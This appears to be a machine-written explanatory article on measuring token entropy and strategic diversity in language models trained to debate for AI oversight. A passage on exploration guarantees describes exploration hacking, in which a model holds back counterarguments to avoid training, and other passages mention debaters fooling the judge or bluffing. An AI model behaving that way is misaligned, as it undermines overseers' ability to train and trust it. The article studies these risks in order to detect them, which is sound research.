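# Token entropy and the strategic diversity of arguments made by language-model debaters

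## How language models are trained to debate, and why their range of arguments matters

Token entropy and strategic diversity both measure how varied a language model's output is when it argues before a judge. Token entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next word or piece of a word. Strategic diversity is the number of different kinds of argument the model uses, and how evenly it uses them. Researchers train models to debate in the hope that a debate between two of them will help a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Such training can make a model's speeches more predictable, which could mean that their wording varies less (lower token entropy) or that they draw on a narrower range of arguments (lower strategic diversity).

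### Policies, samples and rewards

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a question, and each response is a sample from it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself.

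In reinforcement learning, the training program samples several responses to the same prompt, gives each a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights so that better-scoring responses become more probable. In the simplest method, the policy gradient, each sampled response y to a prompt x pushes the weights in the direction (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x), where R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the group's average reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. A response that scores below the baseline becomes less probable. A response that the program never samples contributes nothing to the update, even if it would have scored well, though its probability may change along with those of similar responses. Training repeats this step many times, and researchers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, so that they can compare the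 same debater early and late in training.

When a language model is trained on maths problems with known answers, a short program can check each result and assign the reward. For most other work, a person or another model has to judge, and a policy trained against a fixed judge tends to learn what fools that judge. Debate is one proposed remedy for this problem.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

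"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, without listing all the considerations about beaches and weather, and a debater who abandons its line ("no, Hawaii!") has in effect conceded. A single transcript therefore can't show how many kinds of argument a debater can make. Its repertoire, meaning the strategies it uses with more than negligible probability, shows up only across many debates or many samples of the same turn.

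Irving and colleagues proposed training the debaters by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a model improves by playing against itself. The same model can argue both sides, which keeps them roughly equal in strength. This matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

In a common variant, a proposer offers an answer and a critic attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this form at Google DeepMind to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A smaller model with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate by voting eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the remaining share, so a six-to-two decision for the proposer gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic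 0.25, before any penalties for length or formatting.

One policy played both roles under different prompts. For each problem, the training program chose a turn at random, generated the earlier turns once, sampled several responses at the chosen turn, and continued the debate from each response to a verdict. The update used only the chosen turn. The critic therefore learned from comparisons between several of its own critiques of the same solution. If all the critiques make the same argument and the judge rejects them equally, there is no difference in reward for an ordinary policy gradient to reinforce.

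### One round on a flawed solution

Kenton and colleagues reprint a debate round from about 65% of the way through training. The problem is to find the smallest possible product of two sums, x/y + y/z + z/x and y/x + z/y + x/z, where x, y and z are positive and the two sums add up to 8.

The proposer began well by writing E for the first sum, so that the second is 8 − E and the product is E(8 − E), which shrinks as E moves away from 4. It also noticed that the three ratios are the roots of the cubic t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0, which must therefore have three positive real roots. But it checked only that the derivative of the cubic has real roots, which is necessary for three real roots but not sufficient. This gave a lower bound for E of about 3.62. The proposer treated this bound as a value E can take, and arrived at a minimum of about 15.86.

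The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that the cubic has only one real root at this value of E, so no permitted x, y and z produce it and the proposer's minimum cannot be attained. The critic was right, and the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, at E ≈ 3.81.

In the vote that the paper reprints, the judge made several long attempts to work out the correct minimum and never succeeded. It then ruled for the critic on the ground that the critic had supplied. Once the critic had raised the objection, the judge could confirm it without solving the problem.

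A second case from the same paper had no critic. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, a secretary types them from the top of a pile, and letter 8 is done by lunch. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, which left only the choice of which earlier letters remained, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 in the morning, or it might arrive after some of the others have been typed. The right answer is 704. A critic could have refuted the solution by pointing this out in one sentence. Without one, the judge retraced the proposer's steps and approved them. The researchers picked both cases to illustrate how a critic can matter, so the cases are not evidence of how often one does.

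### Why honesty should win, and what that takes for granted

The hope behind debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They argued that if this holds, both debaters at a Nash equilibrium (where neither can do better by changing only its own policy) will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They presented the claim as empirical and said it could fail for some judges or questions.

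The case for training models by debate rests partly on an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge and checks a finished debate about a question q. With one proposal x and one reply y, the proposer wins under optimal play if there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. With more rounds, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge still does only quick checks. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) gave a version for debaters with limited computing time. Where a suitable protocol exists, the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy with the higher expected pay-off, and they offered this as a justification for training by self-play.

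These results all concern the best available strategies. "For every y" covers every reply that anyone could write, whereas a trained critic only samples. If its policy puts a total probability p on replies that expose a given flaw, n independent samples will include at least one such reply with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Eight samples contain a refutation about 57% of the time when p is one in ten, but only 0.8% of the time when p is one in a thousand. In the second case, the theory covers the refutation, but the flawed solution keeps winning in practice. The proposer is rewarded for it, and the critic almost never samples the refutation it could learn from.

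A debater's range of arguments matters because a flaw usually comes to light only if the critic produces the argument that exposes it. A judge can sometimes spot a flaw unaided, and the judge model of Kenton and colleagues could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. But debate is meant for questions that the judge can't settle alone, and on those the judge relies almost entirely on the critic to expose flaws. In one of their prompts, Kenton and colleagues instruct a critic that finds no error not to call the solution correct, because it "may have missed" the mistake, and to direct the judge to the part that most deserves checking.

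The critic's range of arguments matters even though developers need not deploy the critic, because it affects what the proposer learns. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the proposer's first answer is used after training, and that the critic exists to make the training signal accurate. If the critic stops attacking certain errors, training rewards the proposer for making them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only when both sides try as hard as they can to win. They also worry that their limit on the length of critiques, which they needed to stop the critic from fooling the judge, could exclude some substantive objections.

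The first experiment on debate doesn't settle whether training teaches debaters to find refutations. Irving and colleagues had two players argue over which digit an image showed, each revealing a few pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the players weren't trained to debate. They chose every move by a tree search with 10,000 simulated continuations and full access to the judge. The result is decent evidence that honesty has the advantage when both sides search extensively, but a policy that keeps making similar moves searches much less.

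Irving and colleagues wrote that no practical system will reach optimal play, and they described a cycle that might occur during training. Both debaters learn to be honest, and because neither lies any more, they lose the ability to point out lies. Then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. The researchers noted that keeping a pool of opponents from earlier checkpoints sometimes prevents this cycle, but is not guaranteed to.

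### Exploration as an open problem

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) leave the same gap in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI research agent that a company trains by debate and uses internally. It depends on training having come close to a global equilibrium, where no alternative policy would earn either debater much more. As evidence that training has at least converged, they suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable, but a critic that kept using one workable line of attack could pass both checks.

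They therefore also ask for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters are not forgoing high rewards from strategies they have never tried. Nobody yet knows how to obtain such guarantees, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap in their argument. They describe two possible failures. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them, for instance by holding back good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. In the second failure, which involves no intent, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) settles into a local minimum and never reaches the better policy. They guess that exploration hacking is the main danger, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and say they have no good evidence against the second failure.

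A debater's repertoire could shrink because the model is scheming, but ordinary reinforcement of whatever wins most often could also be enough. One test that Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it, to see whether the proposer's reward falls. Another is to take the best of many samples from a trusted model to estimate what a wider search could have earned. Both tests would detect missed reward, but someone would have to examine the speeches themselves to identify which arguments had gone missing.

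Suppose a late checkpoint of the critic predicts each next token with far more certainty than an early one. Training may have narrowed only its wording, or it may also have narrowed its range of arguments. On the problem with the cubic, the critic may have settled on a stock wording for the point about the unreachable value but still be able, on another sample, to work out the true minimum and show that the proposer's figure is too low. Or it may now make the objection about the unreachable value every time, whether or not it fits the flaw.

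## What token entropy measures

Suppose that, on the problem with the cubic, the critic has just written "the cubic has only one real". The next token is almost certainly "root". At the first word of the critique, the model had many more reasonable options. Token entropy puts a number on that difference. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the tokens that could come next, the token entropy at that position is

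H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats. It is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and ln k nats when the model splits the probability equally among k tokens.

In a made-up example where "root" has probability 0.97 and three other tokens have 0.01 each, "root" contributes 0.03 nats and the others 0.046 each, so the entropy is about 0.17 nats. If four possible opening words instead have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four options. Since e^1.28 is about 3.6, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 3.6 equally likely words.

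Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of the token the model then draws. The same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in the next.

### From single tokens to whole speeches

Sequence entropy applies the same formula to complete texts, with π(y | x) as the probability of text y given prompt x. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. It follows that sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the text, an identity that *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) also uses:

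H(Y | x) = −Σ π(y | x) ln π(y | x) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T]

The expectation is needed because the entropy of later tokens depends on which tokens were drawn earlier. Take a two-token text whose first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the second token is certain, and after B, there are four equally likely options. The sequence entropy is ln 2 + ½ · 0 + ½ · ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Computing the entropy directly from the five possible texts, one with probability 1/2 and four with probability 1/8 each, gives the same answer.

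Researchers who monitor training usually divide the summed token entropy of each response by its number of tokens and average the results, as *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does. This average doesn't reflect the length of the responses. A critique of 200 tokens at 0.2 nats each totals 40 nats, and one of 50 tokens at 0.4 nats each totals 20. A critic that moved from the first to the second would double its average entropy while halving its sequence entropy. Adding 100 tokens of stock phrases, each almost certain, to a 100-token critique would halve the average and leave the sequence entropy about the same.

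According to *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), dividing by length assumes that a text's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. That seems doubtful for debate speeches, because a longer speech has room for a second objection. The length itself can also be uncertain. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) writes the entropy of a sequence as the entropy of its length plus the entropy of the text given that length. When a critic might stop after one objection or go on to another, that choice adds to the sequence entropy but adds little to the per-token average, because it is divided across every token in the speech.

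### Entropy collapse and its causes

During reinforcement learning, token entropy often falls quickly towards zero, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues trained eleven models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

The basic cause is that training raises the probability of rewarded tokens, and these tend to be tokens that were already likely. In the example of the four opening words, moving the likeliest from 0.4 to 0.5 and shrinking the others in proportion lowers the entropy from 1.28 to 1.20 nats. Moving the rarest from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it to 1.35. Cui and colleagues derived an approximation for the change at one position under a simple policy gradient:

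ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln π(a), π(a) · A(a))

Here a is a possible next token, η is the learning rate, and A is the advantage, which is the reward minus the baseline. The covariance is positive when more likely tokens also lead to higher rewards, as they usually do when a model is already fairly good at a task. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance in one run and found that it stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier problems.

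Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested how reward affects token entropy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The model's average token entropy was about 0.37 before training. It fell to 0.015 when they updated only on tokens from responses that scored at or above the baseline, and rose to 0.88 when they used only those at or below it. Sampling mostly draws likely tokens, so rewarding them mostly sharpens the distribution and penalising them mostly flattens it.

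The process also creates a feedback loop. *STARE* (2026) explains that a sharper policy samples rare tokens less often, so training has fewer chances to reinforce them.

The number of updates per batch is one of several training details that affect how far entropy falls. To save time, a training program often generates a large batch of responses and updates the model several times on portions of it. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an older version of the policy, so the later updates are "off-policy". With one, two and four updates per batch, Jin and colleagues measured final entropies of 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018. Going from one update to four raised the training reward by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it raised average accuracy on the maths tests by less than one percentage point. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also links extra updates to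 faster entropy collapse, and early collapse to worse test results.

Clipping also affects entropy. To keep updates small, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio of new to old leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A token with probability 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6 before the limit applies, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Entropy ended at 0.54 when Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, and at 0.016 when they loosened the lower limit to 0.72, which lets training suppress rare tokens faster. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy moved in the same directions in experiments that removed each limit in turn.

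Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping lowers entropy even when a coin flip sets the reward. The covariance formula, which leaves out clipping, predicts no change in that case. So a fall in entropy doesn't show that a model has learned anything, because clipping could in principle lower entropy even if the judge's verdicts were random.

Entropy also falls further when the training data is less varied. When Jin and colleagues cut the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616, final entropy dropped from 0.118 to 0.029 for a random selection and 0.024 for a selection of similar problems. Accuracy on the maths tests changed little by comparison.

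Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that rounding in a common 16-bit number format biases the probability ratio upwards, so rewarded tokens hit the upper limit too early. In one setting, entropy rose instead of collapsing when they used more precise arithmetic. They suggest that rounding may have caused some of the collapses reported earlier.

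### Entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted their runs closely:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of b − a when entropy is zero. Curves fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. The researchers concluded that models gain performance by losing entropy, and that they stop improving when no entropy is left.

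They limited this claim to training without measures to preserve entropy, and noted that other groups had seen different patterns. Results from their own remedy also depart from the curve. By restraining updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance, they kept entropy more than ten times higher and beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points on a 32-billion-parameter model.

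Later work has further weakened the idea of a trade-off between entropy and performance. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value, accuracy on a maths competition still rose and ended above that of the model whose entropy had collapsed. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.80 for coding to +0.67 for following instructions, and was weak for maths. Chen and colleagues found that lowering entropy doesn't by itself improve performance.

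In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, models that kept more entropy over the whole of training reached higher test accuracy, while differences confined to the last steps hardly mattered. This can hold across models even if entropy falls as accuracy rises within each run. But Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found no stable relation between the ranking by entropy and the ranking by accuracy. One objective reduced entropy to nearly zero within the first quarter of training, yet accuracy on a standard maths test still rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger. Each setting had only one run, so small differences in rank mean little, but gains of that size are unlikely to be due to chance.

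*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from such training, recommends reading entropy together with validation results, because low entropy sometimes came from the model usefully narrowing its choices. For debaters, a suitable check would be the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers. A rising win rate would be a poor substitute, since a debater can also win by fooling the judge.

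### The few tokens where a text can branch

An average over all tokens also hides how unevenly entropy is distributed. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write out its reasoning on competition maths problems, and computed the entropy at more than a million token positions. Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of these positions and above 0.672 at only 20%.

The positions with the highest entropy tended to hold words that steer an argument, such as "however", "unless", "because" and "suppose". The lowest-entropy positions held word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can go in different directions from there.

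They tested this by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random token choices are, separately for forking tokens and for all other tokens. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for forking tokens gave far better results than raising it for the others, which could turn the output into nonsense.

They then trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. For a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, was 7.7 points higher on the 2024 edition and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 edition than when training used all tokens. The gains were about 5 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1 point for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results. At the end of training, about 87% of the positions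 in the top 20% by entropy were the same as in the untrained model.

Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, attribute entropy collapse to early overconfidence at a small number of such decision points. They report that restraining about 5% of tokens is enough to preserve diverse reasoning.

These findings come from long mathematical reasoning, and debate speeches may differ. If they are similar, an important change could barely affect the average entropy. For example, a 100-token critique with 20 forking tokens at 1 nat each and 80 other tokens at 0.02 nats each would average 0.216 nats. If entropy fell to zero at the one fork that decides which objection to raise, the average would drop only to 0.206. Also, not every fork involves a choice of argument, since the alternatives can be words like "however" and "but".

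### The case for token entropy as a warning sign

Token entropy is nevertheless the easiest measure of a debater's variety to collect. The model already computes the token probabilities when it writes. Researchers can estimate the entropy without the full distribution at each position by averaging −ln π over the sampled tokens, and Petrenko and colleagues build their controls on those log-probabilities without using extra memory. Researchers can record the entropy at every training step without reading the speeches, sorting them into strategies or asking a judge about them, so they can notice a collapse within the first few hundred steps.

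Some evidence supports this warning. Petrenko and colleagues took models trained on maths and trained them further on tasks that involve operating apps, and also did the reverse. The GRPO models, whose entropy had collapsed, learned the second task poorly, while models that had kept their entropy continued to explore. If debaters behave the same way, a critic with very low entropy might be slow to adapt when the proposer starts making a new kind of mistake.

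In some experiments entropy also tracks the diversity of responses closely. Jin and colleagues trained their model under four settings that pushed entropy up or down to different degrees, and measured the diversity of its answers to AIME problems as training went on. Entropy and diversity had an average correlation of 0.87. To calculate diversity, they took the share of distinct word sequences among all sequences of a given length, and multiplied these shares for lengths one to five. This n-gram diversity measures variety in wording, so two critiques that make the same objection in different words count as diverse. The correlation also comes from a single model, and two quantities that both drift in one direction during training will easily correlate.

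A stronger argument is that a speech determines its strategy, so the uncertainty over strategies on a given question can't exceed the sequence entropy. This limit is informative only when the sequence entropy is low. Suppose a critique of 100 words runs to 130 tokens. At 0.118 nats per token, the final value in Jin and colleagues' standard run, its sequence entropy would be about 15 nats, equivalent to more than four million equally likely speeches, so the limit wouldn't meaningfully restrict the range of strategies. At 0.018, the value after four updates per batch, it would be 2.3 nats, or about ten equally likely speeches. An average that low would be reason to suspect that the critic has few arguments left on that question.

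### What distorts the figure

Token entropy can change for reasons that have little to do with how varied the debater is, and researchers need to rule these out before comparing two checkpoints. Sampling temperature is the easiest to control. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, and Wang and colleagues include this step in their definition of token entropy. In the example of the four opening words, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 1.28 to 1.08 nats without changing the model. The temperature used in training also has a lasting effect. According to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), values above 1 push the policy's entropy up and values below 1 push it down.

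Format tokens, such as headings, numbering and fixed closing lines, are harder to deal with. They count towards the average like any other token. Kenton and colleagues penalised their debaters for formatting errors. A model that learns the required layout assigns those tokens probabilities close to 1, so its average entropy falls even if its arguments are as varied as before. Reports should give response length with the average for the reasons given earlier, and because it can reveal a failed run. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

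Average token entropy also depends on the mix of successes and failures. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong answers than in right ones for all twelve combinations of model and training objective they compared. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, the difference held in all twelve and was statistically significant in ten. If lost debates likewise have higher entropy than won ones, say 0.4 against 0.2, then a critic's average entropy will drop from 0.30 to 0.24 when its win rate rises from 50% to 80%, even if entropy stays the same within won debates and within lost ones.

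Pooling the proposer's and critic's turns can hide a collapse in one role's entropy, because the pooled figure is an average weighted by each role's share of turns or tokens. Suppose the proposer's entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.35 while the critic's falls from 0.40 to 0.15. If each role counts for half, the pooled figure falls only from 0.30 to 0.25. If the program instead averages over all tokens, and the proposer writes nine times as many as the critic, the pooled figure rises from 0.22 to 0.33 even though the critic has lost more than 60% of its entropy. Averaging each role separately avoids this problem, and the averages are easiest to compare if every checkpoint answers the same questions, as with Yu and colleagues' fixed set of 200 prompts.

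## What makes two arguments strategically different

Before researchers can measure strategic diversity, they have to decide which speeches make the same argument. For example, a critic of the flawed solution to the cubic problem could point out that the proposer checked a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for three real roots, show that the proposer's value of E is unattainable, or derive the true minimum of about 15.97. All three objections are correct and support the same verdict. They could count as three arguments, or as one argument ("the answer is wrong") made in three ways.

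### Argument units, strategies and repertoires

An argument unit is one distinct claim or reason extracted from a speech, so repeating a reason in other words adds no new unit. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) studied a transcript of the first television debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016. Annotators had marked 505 inferences, where a speaker gives one statement as a reason for another, and 140 rephrasings, where a speaker only restates something. Counting the rephrasings as new reasons would overstate how many distinct reasons the debate contained.

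An argument strategy is the kind of case a speech makes, whatever its wording. Units usually belong to one question, but a strategy can be reused on others. For example, the fact that a certain cubic has only one real root doesn't help with a problem about triangles. But a critic can use the strategy of the second critique against an answer about triangles, by showing that no triangle has the sides it requires.

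A debater's repertoire leaves out strategies of negligible probability, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, such as one speech in 200. Strategic diversity also depends on how evenly the debater uses its repertoire. Suppose two critics have the same repertoire of four strategies. One uses all four equally often, while the other uses one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Applying the entropy formula to strategies instead of tokens gives 1.39 nats for the first critic and 0.17 for the second, equivalent to 4 and about 1.2 equally common strategies.

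### The rule that links evidence to conclusion

In *The Uses of Argument*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished two questions to ask someone who makes a claim. The answer to "What have you got to go on?" is a set of facts, which he called data. The answer to "How do you get there?" is a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim. In one of his examples, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Unlike the datum, which is only about Harry, the warrant covers every argument of the same type.

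Toulmin's distinction suggests a test for when two arguments are the same, though he didn't propose one. Two speeches use the same strategy when one general warrant, stated without the details of either question, justifies the step from evidence to conclusion in both. In the first critique of the cubic solution, the warrant is that meeting a necessary condition doesn't establish a conclusion. In the second, it is that a value nothing can attain is not a minimum. In the third, it is that an answer is wrong if a correct derivation gives a different one.

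By this definition, changing an argument's wording or topic does not change its strategy. Changing its tone usually does not either, since a scornful critique and a polite one can give the judge the same reason. The exception is when a debater offers its own confidence as a reason ("I have checked this carefully and am certain"), because the judge then has to rely on the debater instead of the reasoning.

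The definition is hard to apply. Toulmin noted that speakers usually state their data but leave their warrants implicit, and that a single sentence can sometimes serve as both. Whoever sorts the speeches therefore has to infer the unstated warrants, and two careful readers may infer different ones.

### Argumentation schemes

Argumentation theorists have catalogued many common patterns of reasoning, called argumentation schemes. Douglas Walton's *Argumentation Schemes and their Application in Argument Mining* sets out the scheme for argument from expert opinion: a source is an expert in some subject, the source asserts a proposition within that subject, and therefore the proposition is true. The conclusion is defeasible, meaning further information can overturn it.

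Each scheme comes with critical questions about its weak points. For expert opinion there are six: how credible the expert is, whether the claim falls within the expert's field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the assertion rests on. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017) point out in *Argumentation Schemes* that a critic with no counterargument ready can go through the list to find one. Researchers could use the same list to identify objections that a trained critic never makes, which they would miss if they sorted only the objections it does make.

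Under this approach, two arguments are of the same type if they fit the same scheme, even if they are about unrelated subjects. Such a catalogue suits debates about policy better than debates about mathematics. According to Macagno and colleagues, deductive logic doesn't adequately capture most of the arguments that schemes describe, but a critique of a proof is largely deductive. A general catalogue might therefore put all three critiques of the cubic solution in one or two broad classes. Macagno and colleagues trace a possible remedy to Aristotle, who distinguished general patterns of argument from those specific to a discipline, such as law or medicine. Researchers could draw up a list for mathematical debates, with entries such as "unattainable value" and "omitted case".

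### Facets, aspects and key points

Researchers who summarise online debates group arguments by the point at issue instead of the form of reasoning. Misra, Ecker and Walker (2017), in *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog*, call such a point a facet. They collected six differently worded sentences about gun control and treat them as versions of one facet, because all six say that criminals will have guns even if the law forbids it.

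Arguments on opposite sides can also share a facet. Someone who calls the death penalty a cruel and unusual punishment and someone who denies it are discussing the same facet. Misra and colleagues asked annotators to rate pairs of arguments from 0 (different topics) to 5 (equivalent in meaning), and a pair that took opposite sides of the same facet could score 3. They didn't believe anyone could draw up a finite list of facets for a topic, because similarity comes in degrees and new facets emerge over time.

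In *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Reimers, Schiller and colleagues (2019) told annotators to ignore stance and judge only whether two arguments concerned the same aspect of a topic. In one of their examples, a call for affordable internet access for everyone matches a warning that only people who pay extra will get a fully working internet, because both are about equal access.

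Stance matters in *From Arguments to Key Points*, where Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) asked a professional debater to write up to seven short key points for each side of 28 topics. Two arguments match if they make the same key point, so arguments from opposite sides never match. In debates between a proposer and a critic, the role largely determines the stance, so researchers can avoid the issue by comparing critics only with critics.

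Facets and schemes can divide the same arguments differently. Two of the key points against a ban on homeschooling are that homeschools can adapt to each child's pace and that ordinary schools have a lot of violence and bullying. A critic could put both in the form of Walton's argument from negative consequences by saying that a ban would harm children. Conversely, if one speaker cites murder rates to show that the death penalty doesn't deter crime, and another cites the opinion of criminologists, they are arguing about one facet with two schemes.

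Strategies are more like schemes than facets. But a critic that always argues from consequences may still raise ten different harms, and for some purposes the differences between those harms matter more than the shared form.

### Hard cases

Suppose two critics argue that the proposer's value of E is unattainable. One shows that the cubic has only one real root at that value, and the other proves that E can never fall below about 3.81. They use different evidence but rely on the same warrant to get from "unattainable" to "not the minimum", so they share a strategy while contributing different units. Each critic also needs a smaller argument to establish its evidence. Toulmin treated such preliminary arguments separately and compared them to the lemmas of a geometrical proof. Classifying the lemmas as well would give two strategies. New evidence can also change the main warrant. For example,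 a critic that says a textbook gives 15.97 relies on authority, even if it reaches the same conclusion as a critic that derives the figure.

A critic may allege the same type of error in different places, such as a dropped minus sign in the second line of one solution and in the ninth line of another. These objections share a strategy because they have the same warrant. But a critic that finds sign errors only near the start of a solution will miss later ones, and a count of strategies won't reveal this. To detect this gap, researchers would have to record the location of each alleged error as well as its type.

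A sound objection and a bluff can also have the same form. Suppose a proposer's solution relies on E = 4, and the critic again declares that the cubic has only one real root there, when it has three positive ones, 1 and (3 ± √5)/2. The warrant is as good as before, but the evidence is false. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Argumentation Schemes* similarly notes that schemes, unlike fallacies, are not inherently bad forms of argument and can carry good reasoning. It is better here to treat bluffing as a separate property from strategy, although everyday speech calls it a strategy, because the same words can be an honest mistake or a deliberate trick, and the transcript may not show which. High strategic diversity therefore does not guarantee quality, since a critic that learned five new ways to bluff would score higher on diversity.

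A critic could also make all three objections to the cubic solution in one speech. If each speech can have only one label, the sorter must either pick a main strategy and lose the others or treat the combination as a separate strategy. Reimers and colleagues ran into this problem when they sorted arguments into groups that couldn't overlap. Without overlap, if argument A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A must belong with C. Their annotators' judgments broke this rule in 376 of 1,714 cases, or 21.9%. One reason is that B can touch on two aspects of a topic and share one with A and the other with C.

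Bar-Haim and colleagues let annotators match an argument to several key points, and 5% of the arguments matched more than one. Another 22.8% were ambiguous because no option got the required 60% of annotators' votes. One ambiguous argument was that homeschooling lets parents push fringe views on their children. Some annotators matched it to the key point that nobody can regulate homeschools, and others to the key point that parents are not qualified to teach.

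Splitting a speech into units before sorting it avoids having to choose one category for the whole speech. It also distinguishes variety within a speech from variety between speeches. For example, a critic that raises the same three objections in every critique of a solution uses three strategies each time, but its strategies don't vary from one critique to the next.

### How finely to divide strategies

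Whether two arguments are strategically different depends on how strategies are classified. The coarsest classification puts every critique of a wrong answer under one strategy, finding an error. A finer one separates attacks on the answer from attacks on the steps, and the finest gives almost every objection its own class. Macagno and colleagues discuss an example from Aristotle that uses the causal rule that fever makes people breathe fast. One speaker reasons that a man has a fever and so must be breathing fast, while another reasons that he isn't breathing fast and so has no fever. These arguments are the same type when classified by the causal rule they use, but different types when classified by logical form.

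The number of schemes is uncertain even within a single book, the 2008 catalogue by Walton, Reed and Macagno. Visser and colleagues work with 60 main types from it, a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews counts 65, and Walton gives a total of 96, which depends on how one classifies the subtypes.

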